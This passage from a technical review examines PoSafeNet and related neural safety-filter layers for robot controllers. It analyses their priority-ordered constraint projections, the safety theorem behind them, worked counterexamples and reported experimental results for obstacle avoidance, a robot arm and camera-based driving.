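| New method without the cut-off | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| New method | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method learned to avoid the obstacle, and it gave up about 40% of the goal return to do so. In a second test with two ranked goals, the version without the cut-off earned a return of 199 for the more important goal and 604 for the other. With the cut-off, the returns were 587 and 459. When the researchers swapped the ranks, the agent again earned more from the higher-ranked goal.

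A strict comparison of the returns in the table would nevertheless rank the new method last, because its return on the most important task is 98 rather than 100. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to random exploration during training and count the task as complete. Their conclusion therefore depends on a threshold for "good enough", much like the thresholds Wongpiromsarn builds into the rules. Good average returns also do not limit any single command, so a car trained this way would still need a safety filter.

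## PoSafeNet: when may constraints be left unranked?

PoSafeNet makes the safety filter the last layer of a trained controller. Wong, Xiao and Rus, who presented it in January 2026, wanted a layer that follows a partial order of constraints and always returns a command, even in states where a quadratic program would have no solution. They train the whole network by imitation, matching its output after the safety layer's corrections to example commands from an expert controller.

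### One network, several orders

The designer supplies the constraints and the partial order. The network has several branches, called heads, and each head works through the constraints in its own linear extension. At every time step:

1. Each head proposes a command from the current observation.
2. The head projects its proposal onto each constraint's half-space in turn, from the lowest priority to the highest.
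3. The network either uses the result of one head or takes a weighted average of all the results.

Three unranked obstacles can come in six orders, and the network for that task had six heads.

The projection formula is easy to train through because its only kink comes from the max(0, ·) term, which ordinary neural networks also contain. Choosing one head is harder because a discrete choice has no gradient, so the "hard" version uses Gumbel-softmax, a standard technique that replaces the choice during training with a random weighting that puts nearly all the weight on one head.

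After training, the hard version appears to use one order for the whole task. Wong and colleagues describe its strategy as "global", and the timings support this. With six heads, a simulated run took 0.28 seconds using hard selection and 1.51 seconds using averaging. With two heads, the times were 0.10 and 0.17 seconds. These ratios are roughly what we would expect if the hard version ran only the chosen head.

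### The safety theorem

The theorem assumes non-interference between every pair of unranked constraints. It has two parts:

- During a pass, only a higher-ranked constraint can break one that the command already met.
- If the result of every head meets the top-ranked constraints, so does any weighted average of the results.

For the first part, suppose the controller has projected onto constraint i, and a later projection onto constraint j breaks constraint i. Since j comes later in the order, it cannot rank below i. If the two were unranked, non-interference would mean that the projection onto j could not break i. So j must rank above i. The second part holds because a half-space is convex, so the average of commands on the allowed side is also on the allowed side.

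As worded, the first part is slightly too strong, because it also covers constraints that the pass has not yet reached. Suppose a lower-ranked constraint requires u ≥ 1, a higher-ranked one requires u ≤ 0, and the head outputs 0. The first projection enforces the lower-ranked constraint by moving the command to 1, which violates the higher-ranked one. The second projection moves the command back to 0. The mistake is harmless, because the argument holds for every constraint already reached, and the pass reaches all of them by the end.

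A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers little when nothing is ranked. If no two constraints in an antichain interfere, a single pass ends with a command that satisfies them all. So the theorem applies to an antichain only in states where its constraints are already compatible and can be applied in any order.

For ranked pairs, the theorem allows a command that satisfies the higher-ranked constraint but violates the lower-ranked one, even when another command would satisfy both. This happened in the opening lane example, when the obstacle projection came last. The strict hierarchy of Arnström and Garofalo would rule out such a command.

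It also assumes that commands can be arbitrarily large. If one constraint ranks above all the others, the last projection always satisfies it, but the brakes or steering may not be able to carry out the resulting command. A designer could add the actuator limits as further constraints, but would then have to decide whether they rank above the obstacle constraint.

### The claim about opposing normals

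Wong and colleagues also argue that if two constraints have opposing normals, enforcing one "necessarily degrades another", so designers must rank or aggregate them and cannot place them in an antichain. They add that the partial order in their method reflects the constraints' geometric compatibility and is not an arbitrary design choice.

The premise is true if "degrades" means "reduces the margin of". But a constraint with a smaller margin may still hold, and if it doesn't, a controller that considers both constraints together may be able to compensate for the lost margin. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how the controller combines its constraints.

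The rule is right about normals that oppose each other at an oblique angle if the projections are applied in a single pass. In the closing wedge between two moving walls, the pass ends at (0.04, 1.28) or (1, 0.8), depending on the order, and the constraint applied first is violated by 0.96. The order therefore ranks the two walls even if the designer left them unranked, and the designer gets no warning that one constraint has failed.

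The failure can cause a collision if it continues. Suppose the proposed command stays at zero while the walls advance at 2 m/s from 1 m away, and the controller always projects onto the second wall's constraint last. The first wall reaches the robot after about 0.57 seconds. A quadratic program with both constraints would keep the robot clear of both walls indefinitely, although the robot would have to move at up to about 4.5 m/s.

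### Averaging across orders

In the wedge, averaging the two orders breaks both constraints, although it may seem fairer than picking one. Equal weights give (0.52, 1.04), which breaks each constraint by 0.48. Other weights only divide the same total shortfall differently. If the order that ends with the second wall has weight θ, the first constraint fails by 0.96θ and the second by 0.96(1 − θ), so each constraint holds only if the order that ends with the other wall has no weight.

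If the robot keeps averaging with equal weights, both walls reach it at the same time, after about 0.83 seconds. Switching rapidly between the two orders would have nearly the same effect, because the robot's motion depends on the average of the commands it receives.

The average is also not a good compromise when the two constraints cannot be met together. If each velocity component is limited to 1.5 m/s, no command satisfies both constraints, but (0.75, 1.5) violates each by only 0.25.

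Averaging heads comes from an earlier system, *ABNet* (Xiao, Wang and Rus, 2024), where it was safe because each head's quadratic program contained all the constraints. Every head's command therefore lies in every half-space, and so does any weighted average. The heads may use different values of the final gain, which shifts the boundaries, but they share the earlier gains of their high-order barriers. The average command therefore meets the condition for the average of the final gains.

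In ABNet, averaging also smooths out noise. In a test with one obstacle and noisy observations, the spread of the acceleration commands was 0.047 for a single BarrierNet, 0.030 for ten heads and 0.013 for a hundred. PoSafeNet also averages its heads, but each may satisfy a different constraint, so it loses the property that made averaging safe in ABNet. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that outside the theorem's conditions, the average is an "empirical performance heuristic rather than a formal safety guarantee".

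### Layers that consider all the constraints together

A joint solver doesn't need a ranking as long as some command satisfies every constraint. In the wedge, it returns (1, 2) even though the normals oppose each other and neither wall ranks above the other. Two papers from 2026 weaken the objection that solving a quadratic program takes time and complicates training.

Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, use a layer that enforces all the constraints together without an iterative solver. It leaves the network's proposal alone if it is already safe. Otherwise:

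1. It takes each constraint separately, and each group of m constraints, where m is the number of command components.
2. For each of these, it moves the proposal to the nearest command that meets the chosen constraints exactly. A learned adjustment can then slide the result along their boundary.
3. It discards every candidate that breaks any constraint and returns the one closest to the proposal.

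Without the learned adjustment, the wedge has three candidates. Projecting onto the first boundary gives (1, 0), which breaks the second constraint, and projecting onto the second gives (−0.6, 0.8), which breaks the first. The boundaries cross at (1, 2), which satisfies both constraints. When the command has two components, this procedure gives exactly the quadratic program's answer.

If every command component has limits, as in Zhao and colleagues' setting, at least one candidate passes whenever the constraints are jointly feasible, because the set of allowed commands then has corners, each at a point where m boundaries cross. If some components were unlimited, the set might have no corners, and the shortened list of groups could miss every safe command.

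With two command components, three constraints give six candidates and, if unranked, six possible orders. Ten constraints give 55 candidates but more than 3.6 million orders. PoSafeNet can use only some of the orders, but a designer then has to choose which ones to leave out.

Zhao and colleagues tested the layer on a simulated point robot among three polygonal obstacles, with limits on its position and velocity. The layer never violated a constraint in five training runs with different random seeds. It took 11.3 seconds on the test set, compared with 13.3 to 14.5 seconds for the quadratic programs, a modest gain in speed. The layer's command can jump when a different candidate becomes the closest. A fixed order of projections avoids such jumps as long as the constraints change continuously and no normal reaches zero.

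The number of candidate groups grows quickly with the number of command components. Ten robots with two components each and 45 pairwise constraints would have about three trillion groups to check. For problems of this size, *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (Li, Kan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the quadratic program but reduces the computation needed to solve it and train through it. The method adds a variable for the spare margin of each constraint, then alternates between two easy steps until the result settles. One step keeps the margins from going negative, and the other makes them agree with the command. For training, the method computes gradients through the last iteration only.

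They trained controllers for up to 100 simulated quadcopters at once, with 1,200 state variables and 400 command components. Training used about 2 GB of graphics memory, while the two comparison methods exceeded the 16 GB limit. The barriers stayed positive in the test runs.

This is good evidence that a joint layer can scale, but weaker evidence about conflicts. Li and colleagues' convergence theory assumes that the constraints have linearly independent normals, and such constraints are always compatible if there are no command limits. The assumption excludes the two edges of a lane and any state with more constraints than command components.

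When the constraints are incompatible, none of these joint layers can return a safe command. A designer then needs slack, a ranking or some other way to choose. Sah and Keshavan's fallback, for example, maximises the worst margin without ranking any pair of robots. The rulebooks of Censi and colleagues also allow unranked rules to conflict, provided that something outside the rulebook makes the choice.

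### Opposite limits and turning normals

The rule also fails for exactly opposite normals when there is room between the two limits, as in the corridor with fixed walls and PoSafeNet's own driving task. Under the rule, the left and right lane edges should not form an antichain, but Wong and colleagues leave them unranked. This is correct if the gains are equal on both sides, because the two half-spaces then always overlap.

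The order of such a pair makes no difference. A proposed command cannot exceed both limits, so at most one of the two projections changes it. Projecting onto the left and right edge constraints in either order therefore gives the same command, and the later projection onto the obstacle constraint starts from the same point. With equal gains, the two linear extensions in the driving task always turn the same proposal into the same command.

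Another difficulty is that the normals turn as the robot moves, while the partial order stays fixed. For a robot whose control input is its velocity, the normal for a round obstacle points from the obstacle's centre to the robot. The normals for two obstacles oppose each other exactly when the robot is inside the circle whose diameter is the segment between the two centres. If the centres are 4 m apart and the robot crosses the midpoint at right angles to that segment, the normals oppose each other from 2 m before the midpoint to 2 m after it.

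Any robot that drives between two obstacles has to cross this circle. Under the rule, the designer could leave the obstacles unranked outside the circle but would have to rank or merge them inside it. A ranking fixed for the whole task can't reflect that change. It would also be hard to justify, because stationary obstacles cannot create a conflict for such a robot.

These difficulties arise because the rule uses the partial order to represent both importance and compatibility. Whether a pedestrian matters more than a lane edge stays the same as the robot moves, but whether two constraints are compatible depends on the state. In the experiments, Wong and colleagues base their rankings on the meaning of the task. They list the need for such knowledge as a limitation and hope that future systems will learn partial orders from data. A learned order would face the same difficulty if it stayed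 fixed while the robot moved.

### Three obstacles and no ranking

The order of the constraints could matter most in the first experiment. A simulated wheeled robot, controlled through its turning rate and acceleration, had to get past three unranked round obstacles to reach a goal. Wong and colleagues ran each controller 100 times, with noise of up to 10% of the commands' size. In the table below, the safety margin is the barrier's value, measured in squared distance.

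| Controller | Runs without solver failure | Lowest safety margin | Final distance from goal | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 100% | −81.0 | 26.6 | 0.03 s |
| DFBNet | 78% | −80.8 | 19.4 | 5.5 s |
| DFBNet with slack | 100% | 0.14 | 15.4 | 6.6 s |
| BarrierNet | 44% | −44.0 | 7.8 | 7.1 s |
| BarrierNet with slack | 83% | −0.00002 | 14.1 | 7.5 s |
| ABNet | 35% | −61.3 | 13.1 | 36.4 s |
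| PoSafeNet, average | 100% | 1.63 | 12.4 | 1.5 s |
| PoSafeNet, hard | 100% | 0.00 | 11.0 | 0.3 s |

PoSafeNet always returned a command, never entered an obstacle, and was far faster than the controllers that solve a quadratic program. It is guaranteed to return a command as long as no normal is zero, because each projection is a formula that divides by |A|². A normal close to zero can still make the correction enormous.

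The safety results don't set PoSafeNet apart as clearly. DFBNet with slack also returned a command at every step and stayed outside the obstacles, though it finished further from the goal. Its tracking error was 0.025, between 0.020 for the hard version of PoSafeNet and 0.029 for the averaged version. BarrierNet with slack missed perfect safety by so little that the difference could be rounding error. The hard version's lowest margin was zero, so the paper's statement that PoSafeNet kept strictly positive margins in all trials is true only of the averaged version.

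Wong and colleagues argue that enforcing the three constraints simultaneously often leaves no solution. But their training and test data came from a controller whose quadratic programs included all three obstacles at once. These programs supplied the commands for 208 trajectories with about 75,000 recorded states, so the task itself doesn't force the constraints into conflict. The trained baselines must have reached states that the expert avoided, used less suitable barrier parameters or run into numerical problems.

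The percentages in the table don't measure how often the constraints conflicted, because the paper counts solver failures and instability together with true infeasibility. For example, BarrierNet with slack failed in 17% of runs. A program in which every constraint has slack always has a solution, so numerical problems probably contributed to those failures.

The paper doesn't report the angles between the normals either. The theorem explains PoSafeNet's success if the obstacles never interfered during the runs, but not if they did, though success despite interference would still be encouraging. A comparison with a joint layer such as Zhao and colleagues' would help show whether the multiple orders contribute anything beyond speed.

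The speed advantage also depends on the solver. The baselines used a general-purpose solver and took roughly 15 to 20 milliseconds per step, except for ABNet, which took about 100. PoSafeNet's hard version took less than 1 millisecond. But the ElastiQP solver of Morton and colleagues took 54 microseconds for a humanoid with 28 joints. *ABNet* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also presents a faster form of the method that replaces the solver with a formula, but Wong and colleagues did not use it because the formula handles at most two constraints.

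### An arm with joint limits

In the second experiment, a two-link arm had to follow a path with its tip while avoiding an obstacle. The angle between the links also had to stay between a lower and an upper limit, and both limits ranked above the obstacle. The commands are the angular accelerations u₁ and u₂ of the links. The second derivative of the angle between them is u₂ − u₁, so the normals for the lower and upper limits are opposite, (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The network had two heads, which matches the two possible orders of these limits. As with the lane edges, equal gains would make the two orders equivalent.

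This is a better test of the safety layer than of the ranking. The expert that supplied the training data avoided the obstacle but ignored the joint limits, so the layer had to enforce them. Both versions of PoSafeNet kept within the joint limits and avoided the obstacle in all 100 runs, with lowest obstacle margins of 0.20 for the average version and 0.02 for the hard version. The ranking was meant for situations where the arm must enter the obstacle to protect its joints, so these runs never required it.

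BarrierNet with slack also stayed within the joint limits in every run, but its tip went into the obstacle, with a lowest margin of −4.07. It finished 0.41 from its target, closer than the hard version (0.53) but farther than the average (0.36). PoSafeNet was again much faster, taking 0.10 or 0.17 seconds per run compared with 1.60. ABNet became unstable, and solver failures stopped 16% of its runs with slack and 24% without.

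### Driving from camera images

The driving experiment has the clearest conflict, because a car often cannot pass an obstacle without leaving its lane. The network received images from a front camera and controlled steering rate and acceleration. It learned from about 400,000 pairs of images and commands in VISTA, a simulator built from recordings of real drives. In each test, two obstacles stood ahead of the car, the first 20 to 30 m away and the second 30 to 40 m beyond it, each up to 1.5 m from the centre of the lane.

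The table compares the two versions of PoSafeNet with the versions from the ordering test described at the start, which use a single order chosen by hand. Each version was tested in 100 runs.

| Version | Runs with a crash | Time outside lane | Mean distance from lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle last, fixed order | 0 | 32% | 1.73 m |
| Lane edges last ("wrong order") | 59 | 0% | 0.99 m |
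| Hard selection | 0 | 37% | 1.40 m |
| Average | 0 | 20% | 1.03 m |

With the lane edges last, the network crashed while following the ranking it was given, which shows how important it is to choose the right ranking. Wong and colleagues attribute the lane departures under the fixed order to enforcing obstacle avoidance first. However, their theorem projects onto obstacle avoidance last, and only that order is consistent with the absence of crashes under the fixed order.

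The other three versions all put the obstacle last and differ only in the order of the lane edges. If the edges have equal gains, that order has no effect and can't explain differences between the versions. Wong and colleagues observe that the hard version keeps to one side of the lane and attribute this to its choice of a single order. With equal gains, a more likely cause is the proposals of the different heads, which training shapes separately. Averaging several proposals may also explain why the averaged version steers more smoothly, as it does in ABNet.

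In this task, averaging the heads' commands does not violate the top-ranked constraint. Every head projects onto the obstacle's half-space last, so all the commands lie inside it, and so does their average. The wedge is different because its two projection orders end with different constraints.

PoSafeNet avoided crashes, whereas BarrierNet and ABNet crashed when given both lane and obstacle constraints. Without the lane constraints, those two also avoided crashes but spent about 30% of the time outside the lane. PoSafeNet's averaged version did better than that, at 20%, and its hard version did worse, at 37%. However, the hard version's worst departure from the lane was smaller, with a lowest lane margin of −0.63 against −0.93 for the averaged version.

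Wong and colleagues also tried a longer ranking that covered, from lowest to highest priority, staying near the centre line, speed, the lane edges and the obstacle. Their plots show the car driving more slowly and closer to the centre than with the original ranking, still without hitting anything. They present this as an illustration and give no numerical results, so it is hard to say how much effect the lower-ranked preferences had.

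### Later discussion

Later work has so far said little about the claim. *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (Mwafise, 2024), a survey since extended to include work from 2026, describes PoSafeNet as provably preserving its priorities but does not examine the non-interference condition that the proof depends on. Wong, Xiao and Rus also worked with Tran and colleagues on BarrierSteer, which merges the barriers with a soft minimum instead of ranking them.
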